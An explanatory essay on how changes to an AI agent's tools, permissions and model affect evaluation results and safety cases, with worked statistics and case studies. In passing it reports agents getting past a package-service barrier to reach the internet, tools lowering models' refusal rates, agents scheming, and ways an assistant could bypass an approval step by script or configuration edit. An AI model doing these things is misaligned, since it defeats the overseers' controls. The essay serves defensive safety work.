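An outside supplier may change a tool without involving its customers. Suppose the office assistant's posting tool runs on a supplier's servers, and the supplier updates it so that every announcement also goes to a public mailing list. The assistant still sees the same name, description and arguments, and it makes the same calls. But the company can no longer undo a posting within minutes by deleting it from its website, because the list's subscribers have already received it by email.

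The Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting tools to agents, deals with only part of this problem. Under its specification as of late 2025, the harness requests a list of tools from the supplier's software (the server) and receives each tool's name, description and argument format. A server can declare in advance that it will send a notice when the list changes, but even then the specification only recommends sending it. The notice doesn't include the details of the change, so the harness has to request the list again and compare it with the old one. If what a tool does changes but its entry in the list stays the same, the server needn't send a notice.

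The supplier can also attach annotations to a tool, which indicate whether it only reads data, can destroy data, has any further effect if a call is repeated, or interacts with the outside world. A harness might use them to decide which calls need a person's approval. But the protocol doesn't check the annotations against the code, so the specification classes them as hints and requires the harness to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If the supplier labelled the posting tool as read-only, by mistake or on purpose, a harness that relied on the label might let the assistant publish without review.

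Companies can add two checks of their own. The first is to pin the tool's version, so that the harness keeps using the same release of the software until somebody chooses to upgrade. The second is to store a fingerprint, or hash, of the posting tool's definition when they test the assistant, then calculate it again at the start of each session. A hash is a short code calculated from a text or file, and in practice any edit produces a different code.

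| What changes | Pinned version | Fingerprint of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Description or argument format | Prevents the change if the definition is part of the pinned software | Detects it |
| Code running on the company's computers | Prevents the change | Misses it if the definition stays the same |
| Code running on the supplier's servers | No effect | Misses it if the definition stays the same |
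| Permissions of the account that the tool uses | No effect | Misses it |

A fingerprint of the software itself would also reveal a new file under an old version number, but the company can calculate one only if it has the file. Pinning also prevents a tool from receiving security fixes. And a fingerprint can't show whether a change matters, since it changes both when someone corrects a comma and when someone adds an argument that makes posts public.

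Neither check would have prevented the incidents of 2026, because those incidents didn't begin with a change to a tool's definition or version. The more direct method is to test the access itself. Anthropic now thinks that checking every route to the internet before the tests began could have revealed the problem with Irregular's machines. Just trying to open an outside web page from one of the machines would probably have been enough. The same attempt would have failed in OpenAI's sandboxes, which had no direct connection to the internet, and that failure could have given false confidence. OpenAI therefore recommends that organizations have their own AI agents continually attack the barriers the organizations rely on.

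The company could do something similar on a small scale by having the assistant post a harmless announcement every day and checking where it appears. That would reveal the public mailing list, but not a private copy the supplier kept on its own servers.

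## When does an old evaluation result still hold for a changed agent?

Repeating every test after every change would be slow and expensive, so the company needs to know which old results it can keep. That depends partly on what the test measured. A result for the best an agent can do often also holds for versions with fewer tools, while a result for how an agent usually behaves may hold only for the version tested.

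### Capability ceilings

An agent's ceiling on a task is the highest success rate it could reach if it made the best possible use of its tools. When the office assistant gets a posting tool, it can still do everything it could do before, because it can simply never call the new tool. Its ceiling therefore can't fall. More generally, let C(T) be the ceiling with a set of tools T. If every tool in a smaller set S is also in T, and the agent can ignore the others, then

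C(S) ≤ C(T).

Suppose evaluators give an agent a shell, a browser and an email account, and establish that it can complete a dangerous task at most 10% of the time. Without the browser, the same agent can't do better than 10%, so the evaluators don't need to test it again. But if an agent does badly with only a shell, that doesn't show it would also do badly with a browser added, just as GPT-4's failure to add six-digit numbers unaided doesn't show it would fail with an online calculator.

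Like removing a tool, narrowing an agent's permissions or closing its network connection only takes options away. A new model version or a different harness can add abilities as well as remove them, so the argument doesn't apply to either. The table shows how the argument applies to three kinds of result.

| Old result | After removing a tool | After adding a tool |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't do the task, even at its best | Still holds | Needs a new test |
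| The agent can do the task | Needs a new test | Still holds if the agent can ignore the tool |
| The agent rarely misbehaves | Needs a new test | Needs a new test |

An agent can't always ignore a tool, because the tool's description takes up space in its context. In *ToolDreamer* (2025), GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 chose tools about equally well from short and long lists, but Qwen3 had room for only about 50 tools. If descriptions crowd out material the agent needs for its task, the best performance it can reach can fall.

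### Why measured scores can break the rule

Evaluators can't directly observe the limit of a model's abilities, because with more effort they might have obtained a higher score than the one they measured. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that a model's performance can always be improved somehow, so evaluators have no clear point at which to stop. If someone later discovers a better technique, a model already in wide use may lack sufficient safeguards. For this reason, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds.

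An agent's score can also fall when it gains a tool. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 easy questions, first with no tools and then with a tool on the same subject that couldn't supply the answer. For example, a model had to name the capital of Australia when given a tool for looking up facts such as a city's current population. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worst, falling from 99.4% to 23.4%. Without tools, it correctly identified an anemometer, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. The scores of GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast barely changed.

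Flash-Lite could still have scored at least 99.4% with the tool by ignoring it. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised its score to 64.4%, still far below that. An evaluator who tested it only with the tool would have badly underestimated its abilities. Evaluators can reduce this risk by also testing smaller sets of tools and using the best score as the estimate for the largest set.

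Tools lower scores in other ways too. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that had the correct value of an identifier but used a wrong one from a web search. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that expanding a library from 100 to 500 scientific tools sometimes reduced accuracy, probably because the larger library contained more near-duplicates.

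### Why propensities don't follow the rule

An extra option can't lower an agent's ceiling, because the ceiling describes the best of its options. But adding or removing an option can raise or lower a propensity, which describes what the agent actually does. Removing a tool that blacks out confidential figures would make the office assistant leak more of them, but in the scheming study by Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, removing a single tool made agents scheme far less often.

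Merely having tools available can change how often a model refuses. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests with and without tools. All eight refused less often with tools, even when the instructions told them to reply in ordinary conversation. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 55.1%, and Gemma-4-12B's from 93.5% to 87.1%. A system prompt that encouraged tool use without providing any tools had little effect. But the scoring also differed. A language model judged the replies in the tests without tools, while a program checked those in the tests with tools only for calls to the relevant functions. The results therefore don't show how harmful the replies without such calls were.

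*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) also found, using 2,304 prompts, that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. In the worst case, the gap between the two was 66% of the requests refused in chat.

### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose the company claims that the assistant's drafts are accurate because 300 test runs produced no factual errors. If the true error rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The bound applies only to tasks like those in the test.

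The company now adds the posting tool, and the assistant calls it in 5% of tasks. If the other runs go exactly as before, they produce errors in at most 1% of all tasks. In the worst case, every run that calls the tool produces an error, which adds another 5% and raises the bound to about 6%.

The company could tighten this bound by testing the tasks that lead the assistant to call the tool. After 59 such runs without an error, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of them go wrong. Runs that call the tool would then add at most 0.25% (5% of 5%), for a total of about 1.25%. Confidence in the combined figure is a little lower, at least 90%, because either bound could be wrong.

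Both calculations assume that runs without a call go as before. That is doubtful, because the model reads the tool's description in every run. In Paturi and colleagues' trials, Flash-Lite answered 0.6% of the questions wrongly without the unnecessary tool, and called the tool in only 7.8% of trials when it was available. The same reasoning would predict at most 8.4% wrong answers with the tool, but the actual figure was 76.6%. For GPT-OSS 20B, the reasoning would have worked, since the predicted maximum was 6.6% and the actual figure was 5.4%. The company can find out whether the shortcut is safe for its own model only by running some of the old tasks with the new tool available.

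### Detecting a small change

A company that reruns its whole test needs a large number of runs to notice a small increase in failures. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%, using a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The number of runs it needs for each configuration is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 765.

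The value 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle term measures how much the two results vary by chance. With only 300 runs per configuration, the company would miss the increase more than half the time. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% would take about 7,800 runs per configuration, so direct comparison is a poor way to find changes in very rare failures.

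Too few runs can also make a tool look unimportant. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) reports that a programming agent's accuracy did not change significantly when it lost two tools, one for reading team discussions and one for reading project plans. The study ran each model 25 times with each set of tools. If an agent succeeds about half the time, the difference between two groups of 25 runs has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. The tools may well have been useless for these tasks, which depended mainly on reading logs, but the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence for that.

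### Showing that two configurations are equivalent

To show that a change made little difference, researchers use an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and then test whether the data rule out both a rise and a fall of at least that size. At the usual 5% significance level, they conclude that two configurations are equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within the margin.

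Two configurations can be detectably different and still equivalent in this sense. Gringras found that the critic harness had a statistically significant effect on safety scores, but the effect was clearly smaller than the 2-point margin. When Gringras compared each of the three harnesses with direct questions on each of the four benchmarks, only 4 of the 12 comparisons passed the equivalence test. An overall result can therefore support a claim of equivalence even when most of the separate results don't support it.

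The conclusion also depends on the margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points when comparing eight models with similar results, because the gap between these models and another group was 30 to 48 points. For an agent that fails 1% of the time, a 5-point margin would be too wide, since a fivefold increase in failures could count as equivalent. With a 1-point margin, the company would need about 1,700 runs per configuration for an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the true rate had stayed at 1%, or about 1,200 if it only wanted to rule out an increase.

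An agent's average score can also stay about the same while its results on individual tasks change. Paturi and colleagues tested models that had used the tool earlier in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by only 2.4 points, but its result changed on 160 of the 499 questions it had answered correctly without the tool. It lost 86 correct answers and regained 74. They asked each question once in each condition, so some of these changes may be random. Still, a company should check its most important tasks separately, because an improvement in routine announcements wouldn't make up for new errors in safety notices.

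### Fifteen optional tools

If a supplier offers 15 tools that can each be on or off, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible configurations. Testing each of them 765 times would take about 25 million runs. But there are only 105 pairs of tools, and software engineers have long reduced the number of tests by using pairwise testing, in which every pair of settings appears in at least one tested configuration. For any two tools, this means testing with both on, both off, and each one on while the other is off.

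*Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (Choi, Kim and Oh, 2011) recounts a theorem by which seven configurations are enough to test every pair of 15 tools with both on, both off, and each on without the other. The first configuration has every tool on. Each tool is also on in exactly two of the other six, and no two tools have the same two. This works for 15 tools because there are 15 ways to choose two configurations from six. Any two tools are on together in the first configuration. Because their other two configurations aren't identical, each tool is on at least once while the other is off. Between them, they use at most four of the six, so both are off in at least two.

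Pairwise testing works well for ordinary software because few faults involve many conditions at once. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues report in *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (2016) that one or two settings caused most of the failures studied by NIST, the US standards institute, and that no known failure had involved more than six. In eight trial projects at Lockheed Martin, testing combinations of settings cut testing costs by about 20% and improved coverage by 20% to 50%.

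But testing pairs can miss dangers that depend on three tools. Suppose the assistant leaks confidential figures when it can read files and post but has no blackout tool. In the seven-configuration plan, the reading tool might be on in configurations 1, 2 and 3, and the posting tool in 1, 4 and 5. Both would be on only in configuration 1, where the blackout tool is also on, so the test would never include the dangerous combination. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six settings for strong assurance. Covering three at a time still takes few configurations; according to Choi and colleagues, 12 are enough for 11 tools.

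Agents also differ from ordinary software in ways that weaken the method. A software fault usually appears whenever its conditions are met, but an agent may leak a figure in one run out of a hundred, so each of the seven configurations would need hundreds of runs. An agent also won't necessarily use a tool it has, and the danger may depend on what is in a file, as it did with the published API key. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests image classifiers and other deep-learning systems, treats the idea that few conditions interact as an assumption. NIST's evidence for this idea comes from conventional software, so it may not hold for agents.

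### Writing down the assumptions

Others can reuse any evaluation's results more safely if they know what the evaluators assumed. In a November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed its main assumptions alongside OpenAI's assertions about them. METR assessed whether this model, or OpenAI models developed over the next six months, could make AI research more than ten times faster or survive on their own outside human control. It considered both unlikely, barring a major breakthrough or other break in the trend.

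The table gives three of the assumptions. The last column adds an example of a later change that would undermine each one.

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assertion | Change that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Its results agree with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically | A new internal tool that makes the model much more capable |
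| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety or security at OpenAI | The model has no security-critical access without some human oversight | Permission to alter security settings without review |
| Training did not encourage the model to mislead evaluators | OpenAI had not suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Further training that rewards hiding such reasoning |

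METR did not verify these assertions and says it assumed they were true. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result. OpenAI could also have been honestly mistaken, as it was in 2026 about what its test agents could reach. The list is still useful because someone who learns of a change to the model's tools can see which part of the argument it affects.

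METR tested some of its other assumptions itself. The model's time horizon was under an hour in OpenAI's Codex harness, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness, though the two tests used slightly different tasks. METR also found seven faulty tasks, some of which required affordances that the agent didn't have. Without these seven tasks, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes.

The report also included a safety margin. METR used past progress to calculate an upper limit of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026, then raised it to 20 hours to allow for other reasonable methods of calculation. It still considered 20 hours too low for either danger. The forecast covered only six months, so it has now expired even if nobody has changed the model's tools.

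### Models that keep learning

All of these methods assume that the model itself stays the same between tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that this assumption would fail for a model that kept updating its parameters while people used it. Developers currently train a model, freeze its parameters, test it and release it, so the test results describe the same model that people use. A model that learned from each conversation would gradually change until the old results no longer described it.

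The essay's example is a programming assistant that refuses to write malicious software. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it may gradually refuse less often, although nobody has attacked it or meant to change its behaviour. The same parameters store its safety training and everything else it has learned, so new learning can overwrite that training. Constant retesting may not help, because the model could learn from the tests how to pass them.

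The essay suggests requiring a new test whenever a model has changed too much since it was last tested, logging what the model learns, and keeping the parts that produce safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. It says none of these ideas is fully developed. A limit on how much a model can change would be useful only if researchers could measure that change in a way that predicted differences in behaviour. The essay also says that the most advanced models do not yet learn in this way on a large scale and probably won't for some time.

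The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative deliberately excludes memory and document retrieval, which leave the parameters unchanged. The distinction matters for repairs, because a developer can delete a harmful note but doesn't know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's parameters. It matters less for deciding whether an old test still applies, because agents that save notes and scripts already exist, and they can also drift from the configuration that evaluators tested.

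### Retest everything, or test one demanding configuration?

The safest policy would be to retest every new configuration before anyone uses it. Evaluators would not have to assume that a tool is harmless or that the agent will ignore it, and retesting is the only direct way to measure an agent's propensity after a change.

Retesting can also be expensive. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that testing 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if each run cost $5 to $15. The 100 runs are meant to detect a 10-point drop in the success rate, but they seem to be enough only if the old rate is known. If both rates have to be estimated, detecting a drop from 90% to 80% takes about 214 runs of each configuration. Shorter tasks are far cheaper. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each.

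Bhardwaj checks the results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough, which cut the number of runs by 78% in his experiments. His method can also return "inconclusive", so a short test doesn't have to end in a pass or a fail. Another of his methods compares how the agent worked, including which tools it used. He reports that this comparison detected 86% of changes in a case where pass-or-fail results detected none. But a change in how the agent works may be harmless, so somebody still has to examine it.

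Frequent retesting has other drawbacks. If a company tests 20 harmless changes with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Waiting for test results can also delay a security fix.

The alternative is to test one configuration with more tools, wider permissions and better elicitation than the agent will have in use, and to require a result well below the danger level. By the ceiling argument, a single careful test of this kind covers every smaller set of tools, as well as later changes that don't give the agent anything missing from the test. The margin allows for imperfect elicitation and for improvements discovered later.

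Nobody has a reliable way to choose the size of the margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company for not explaining in enough detail how it makes sure its "safety buffer" is wide enough. Judging by past results, a margin of 10 points would cover most of the differences between competent programming harnesses, but not the 36 points that Claude Opus 4.5 gained on CORE-Bench in Claude Code. A margin wide enough to cover that gain could lead a company to reject many harmless agents.

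The demanding test can be dangerous to run, as AISI found when it gave agents internet access. It may also overstate the risk of a limited product. An office assistant that has only two file tools would look far more dangerous than it is if it were tested with a shell and an open network connection. Most importantly, the ceiling argument doesn't apply to propensities, because an agent that behaves well with many tools may behave worse with fewer.

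A reasonable compromise is to use the demanding test for capabilities and retest behaviour after any change that gives the agent a new way to cause harm. Sharkey and colleagues similarly argue that audits should be proportional to a system's capabilities and available affordances. Under this policy, correcting a spelling mistake in a tool description might require rerunning only a few dozen of the old tasks, while adding a posting tool would require a full set of new ones.

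For the office assistant, a demanding test might show that the model can't break into other companies' systems even with a shell and an open connection. That result would still hold after the company added the posting tool, but only if the tested agent also had the tool's login details for the website. It wouldn't show how often the assistant publishes a confidential figure when a manager asks for an ordinary announcement. The company would have to measure that with the posting tool added, preferably on a copy of the website that the public can't see.

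## What happens to a safety case when the agent's tools change?

A manager deciding whether to use the office assistant needs to know how the separate test results on break-ins and leaked figures fit together, and which dangers they leave out. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power write this reasoning down in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI models also write safety cases explaining why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

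### A small safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the assistant can't publish anything". Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning for why certain evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together support a larger one. The top claim is usually that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context.

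Suppose the company writes a safety case for the original assistant, which has one tool for reading staff files and another for writing drafts. The top claim is that the assistant is acceptably safe for preparing announcements. The context lists the model version, the harness, the two tools, and the employee who reviews each draft and copies the approved text to the website. The company will accept the publication of at most one confidential figure a year.

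Its argument is that the assistant could do harm in only four ways: by exposing confidential information, putting errors in announcements, damaging staff files or attacking other systems. The table lists the sub-claims covering these dangers and what happens to each when the company adds the posting tool.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | With the posting tool |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't publish anything | It has no tool for this, and an attempt to open an outside web page failed | False |
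| Reviewers catch nearly all confidential figures | They struck out 97 of 100 figures that the company had planted in drafts | Needs a new trial, or is irrelevant if posts go out unreviewed |
| Fewer than 1% of drafts contain an error | 300 test runs without an error | Needs new runs with the tool available |
| The assistant can't change or delete staff files | The file server gives it read-only access | Stands |
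| The assistant can't break into other systems | The model failed even with a shell and an open connection | Stands if the tested agent also had the tool's website login |

The reviewers need a new trial because they used to read a document at their own pace and may now see it in a small approval box. The claim about staff files still holds because the file server enforces the restriction, whatever other tools the assistant has.

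The argument also has no sub-claim about timing, because an employee used to decide when to publish. An accurate announcement of a price rise can do damage if the assistant posts it a week early. The company could therefore repair every sub-claim in the table and still have an unsafe assistant.

### Inability and safeguards

Three of the sub-claims are that the assistant can't do something dangerous. The claim that it can't change staff files is the most secure, because it depends on the file server and not on the assistant's tools or skill. The assistant was unable to publish only because it lacked access, so adding one tool made that claim false. The claim about break-ins is more durable because the company tested the model with more access than the assistant has in use. Without an outside barrier like the file server, an argument from inability could fail whenever the agent gets a tool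 that the tests didn't include, since each new tool can increase what the agent is able to do.

A safety argument that relies on a safeguard outside the agent is less exposed to tool changes. If the harness holds every post until an employee approves it, the company can argue that the assistant is safe even if it can leak information and sometimes tries to. Lee and colleagues cite a published sketch of a safety case that relies on control measures around a language-model agent.

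A new tool can still defeat a safeguard by adding to its workload. Suppose the assistant wrote 1,000 drafts a year and 2% of them contained one confidential figure each. Reviewers who missed 3% of those 20 figures would let through 0.6 a year, which meets the company's limit. Now suppose a new tool makes posting so easy that staff request 5,000 announcements a year, and the hurried reviewers miss 20% of the confidential figures. They would let through 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 20 a year, as many as the old assistant would have leaked with no review.

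A tool can also let the assistant bypass the safeguard. For example, the assistant could use a shell to run a script that posts drafts without approval, or use a tool for editing configuration files to switch off the approval step. In Bai and colleagues' prompt-injection tests, attacks on the harness's settings succeeded most often.

The safeguard argument therefore contains its own inability claim, that the agent can't get around the safeguard. OpenAI relied on such a claim when it treated its internal package service as a barrier between its agents and the internet, but the agents got around it in July 2026.

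### Tracing the effects of a change

Tim Kelly and John McDermid, safety engineers at the University of York, set out a method for repairing safety cases in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (1999). They draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, in which lines link each claim to the smaller claims, evidence and context that support it. When something changes, engineers find the part of the diagram that the change contradicts and follow the lines to every claim that depends on it, which is called change-impact analysis. They then judge which of these claims the change actually damages, and repair them with new evidence, a different argument or a change to the system. A repair can damage other claims, so the engineers trace its effects too.

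The context in the assistant's safety case lists only two tools, so it is wrong once the posting tool is added. All five sub-claims depend on that context, so all are suspect until someone checks them. The claim about staff files can be confirmed almost at once. The claim about publishing is now false, and the company might replace it with a narrower one, that the assistant can't publish anything without approval. But reviewers would then have more to approve, so the company would have to repeat its trial with planted figures at the new volume.

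The method would miss the danger of an early price announcement, because it follows only the lines somebody has drawn, and nothing in the diagram concerns timing. To find that danger, the company would have to ask again what could go wrong with an assistant that can publish.

Companies have often left the safety case until the end of a project. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) recounts Kelly's objection that this can force engineers to redesign much of the argument. Kelly preferred a preliminary case after the requirements review, an interim one after the initial design and an operational one before the system enters service. The paper also repeats a warning that engineers who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have, and that this has contributed to serious accidents in aviation and elsewhere. A company runs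 the same risk if it starts from its old test results and looks for reasons why they cover the posting tool.

Loba and colleagues propose a life cycle for an automated vehicle's safety argument that continues after release. The manufacturer sets a baseline for the argument, develops the argument along with the vehicle, and keeps monitoring and updating it while the vehicle is on the road. In their worked example, a vehicle reaches the limits of its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (such as certain roads and weather) in which it may drive itself.

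The vehicle industry also ties claims to measurements from the road, called safety performance indicators, which the standard UL 4600 promotes. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its cars almost never pass too close to cyclists, and set a limit on close passes per million kilometres. If the cars exceed the limit, either the claim is false or something in the argument is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

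### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch on 4 June 1996. The official inquiry, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to guidance software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

One part of this software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number never came near that limit. Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained horizontal velocity about five times faster. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number exceeded the limit and the guidance computer shut down. The backup computer couldn't take over, because it ran the same software and had failed 72 milliseconds earlier. The main flight computer then read the guidance computer's error data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles, which turned the rocket so sharply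 that it broke apart.

The engineers had identified seven numbers that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed these numbers were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the horizontal velocity figure, that was true only on Ariane 4's path. The calculation wasn't needed on Ariane 5 after lift-off. It had stayed in the software because, on Ariane 4, it allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown.

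In safety-case terms, the claim was that the number would always fit. The evidence was sound, but only for Ariane 4's flight path. The software stayed the same while its surroundings changed, much as the assistant's model stays the same when the assistant gains a posting tool. Change-impact analysis would have found the problem if someone had recorded the flight path as a condition of the claim. But the project had left Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance system's requirements, so nobody had an obvious reason to look.

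The backup computer was identical to the first, so it could protect against a broken part but not against a wrong assumption built into both. Similarly, a second reviewer wouldn't help the company if both reviewers trusted the same incorrect label on a salary file.

The comparison with agents is imperfect because the Ariane error was repeatable. Investigators reproduced the failure by running the guidance software with data from the flight, so one realistic simulation before launch would probably have exposed it. An agent with a new tool may fail in only one run out of a hundred, so one successful test would be only weak evidence that it is safe.

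### Safety cases that change with the system

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that the AI alignment community's work on safety cases has significant limitations. Like Kelly and McDermid, they work at York, where researchers have long studied safety cases in other industries. Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies, however, stress that traditional methods suit AI poorly. Engineers can usually freeze an aircraft's software once it is certified, but the owner of an AI product may depend on a model that the supplier updates without notice.

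The assistant's read-only access to staff files is as good a protection after the change as before, so Lee and colleagues are too sweeping when they list expanded tool access among the changes that "invalidate static evidence". But the company can't assume that old evidence still applies, and it has to record a reason for each piece it keeps.

They offer four reusable patterns for AI safety cases. In one of these, the continuous-evolution pattern, new tools trigger a revision of the case, which compares the new configuration with the old one. The company could use this pattern to argue that the assistant's drafts are no less accurate with the posting tool than without it, if it did enough runs to support that conclusion.

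Comparing the new configuration with the old one is less useful for an ability that the old one lacked. The old assistant published nothing by itself, so the new one will make more unauthorized posts unless it makes none. The company can't use a "no worse than before" result on the old tasks to decide how many unauthorized posts to accept. It needs an absolute limit and new tests. Lee and colleagues raise the related problem that AI developers often compare a new system with a person or program that nobody formally certified as safe.

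The other main proposal is *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* by Cârlan and colleagues. As Lee and colleagues describe it, a partly automated management system revises the safety case over time. "Checkable Safety Arguments" connect the safety case's claims to the current state of the AI system, and safety performance indicators connect those claims to live measurements.

For the office assistant, an automatic check could compare the tools in the harness with those listed in the safety case. When the company added the posting tool, the check would flag every claim that depended on the old tool list. An indicator might track how many confidential figures reviewers strike out, and raise an alert if there were more than three per 100 posts.

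An indicator can mislead when the people or software that produce it change. If reviewers strike out two figures per 100 posts in January and none in June, the assistant may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. The company could find out which by continuing to plant figures and checking how many the reviewers catch. If the assistant began posting through a script, the count would exclude its unreviewed posts.

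Indicators also work best for failures that are common and do little harm. The company can tolerate a few struck-out figures while it measures their rate, but it can't wait for an agent to attack several hospitals before it rejects the claim that such attacks are rare. For severe failures, an indicator has to measure an earlier warning sign, such as attempts to reach a blocked address, and someone has to show that attacks start that way.

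### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework. Several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for a run should also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

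The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that these guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or public use of a finished model. They therefore don't apply to a tool that a customer adds later. For training, they recommend that developers attack every service the model could access, such as an internet cache, to find weaknesses. If OpenAI had thoroughly tested its package service this way before July, it might have discovered that agents could reach the internet through it.

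OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases into its own process by November. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. At each stage, OpenAI also assesses whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. This wording covers new tools in principle, because they change the model's access. But a model can gain a tool in the middle of a stage, and a review held only between stages would happen after the tool was already in use.

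OpenAI can also enforce its approvals through Control Room, which The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes as a central system that tracks the company's research tasks and can stop any of them within 35 seconds. Every task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. The software that runs the model requests permission from Control Room before it returns a response, and if Control Room fails, requests for frontier research are blocked. Control Room could catch a new tool only if the approval named the tools it covers.

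This seems to be the closest anyone has come to making a working agent's permission to run depend on a safety case, but it applies to research inside OpenAI. Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a government system for evaluating tenders, and they report that Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated theirs on a template for cyber risks. There seems to be no published trial in which a company kept a safety case up to date while a deployed agent's tools changed, so nobody has shown how many broken claims a system for updating safety cases would catch in practice or how many false alarms it would raise.

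### Assumptions that nobody recorded

The incidents of 2026 suggest that no company can link every claim in a safety case, in advance, to everything that could make it false. A safety case for Irregular's tests might have listed the simulated network and the instructions to the model, but it probably wouldn't have recorded the assumption that an invented company's name matched no real domain. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi has a similar worry about OpenAI's guidelines, which rely on enumeration and ask for a complete account of the remaining risks.

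Instead of relying on individual links, the company could recheck every claim after any change to the configuration. This would catch more errors, but even correcting a comma in a tool description would reopen the whole case. After a few months of such alerts, employees might approve them without looking. Narrower links cause fewer false alarms, but the company has to predict correctly which changes matter to which claims. As with retesting, it could reserve the full check for changes that give the agent a new way to cause harm, and recheck only the linked claims after smaller changes.

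The information needed to notice a broken assumption may also be spread across several organizations. *Safety cases for frontier AI* covers developers of the most advanced models but not other firms that build products on them. The model's developer knows how it trained and tested the model but may never hear about the posting tool. The company knows about the tool but can't inspect the model's training, and the tool's supplier may be the only one that knows posts now also go to a public mailing list. If only one of these organizations maintains the safety case, it will miss changes made by the other two.

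Even within a single organization, people may discover a broken assumption only by using the system. In July 2026, OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). Careful early use can therefore reveal gaps that no link would have flagged, but by then the agent is already doing real work.

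Outside evaluators may notice what a developer's own staff overlook. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

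- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

A new tool wouldn't change what past training rewarded, so the first of these claims could stand. But tests and internal use show only what models did with the tools they had at the time, and a model might behave differently with a new way to act. The fourth claim would need rechecking if the model could use the tool to do part of its reasoning where monitors can't see it. After the four months, someone else will have to do this checking.

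### Small changes that add up

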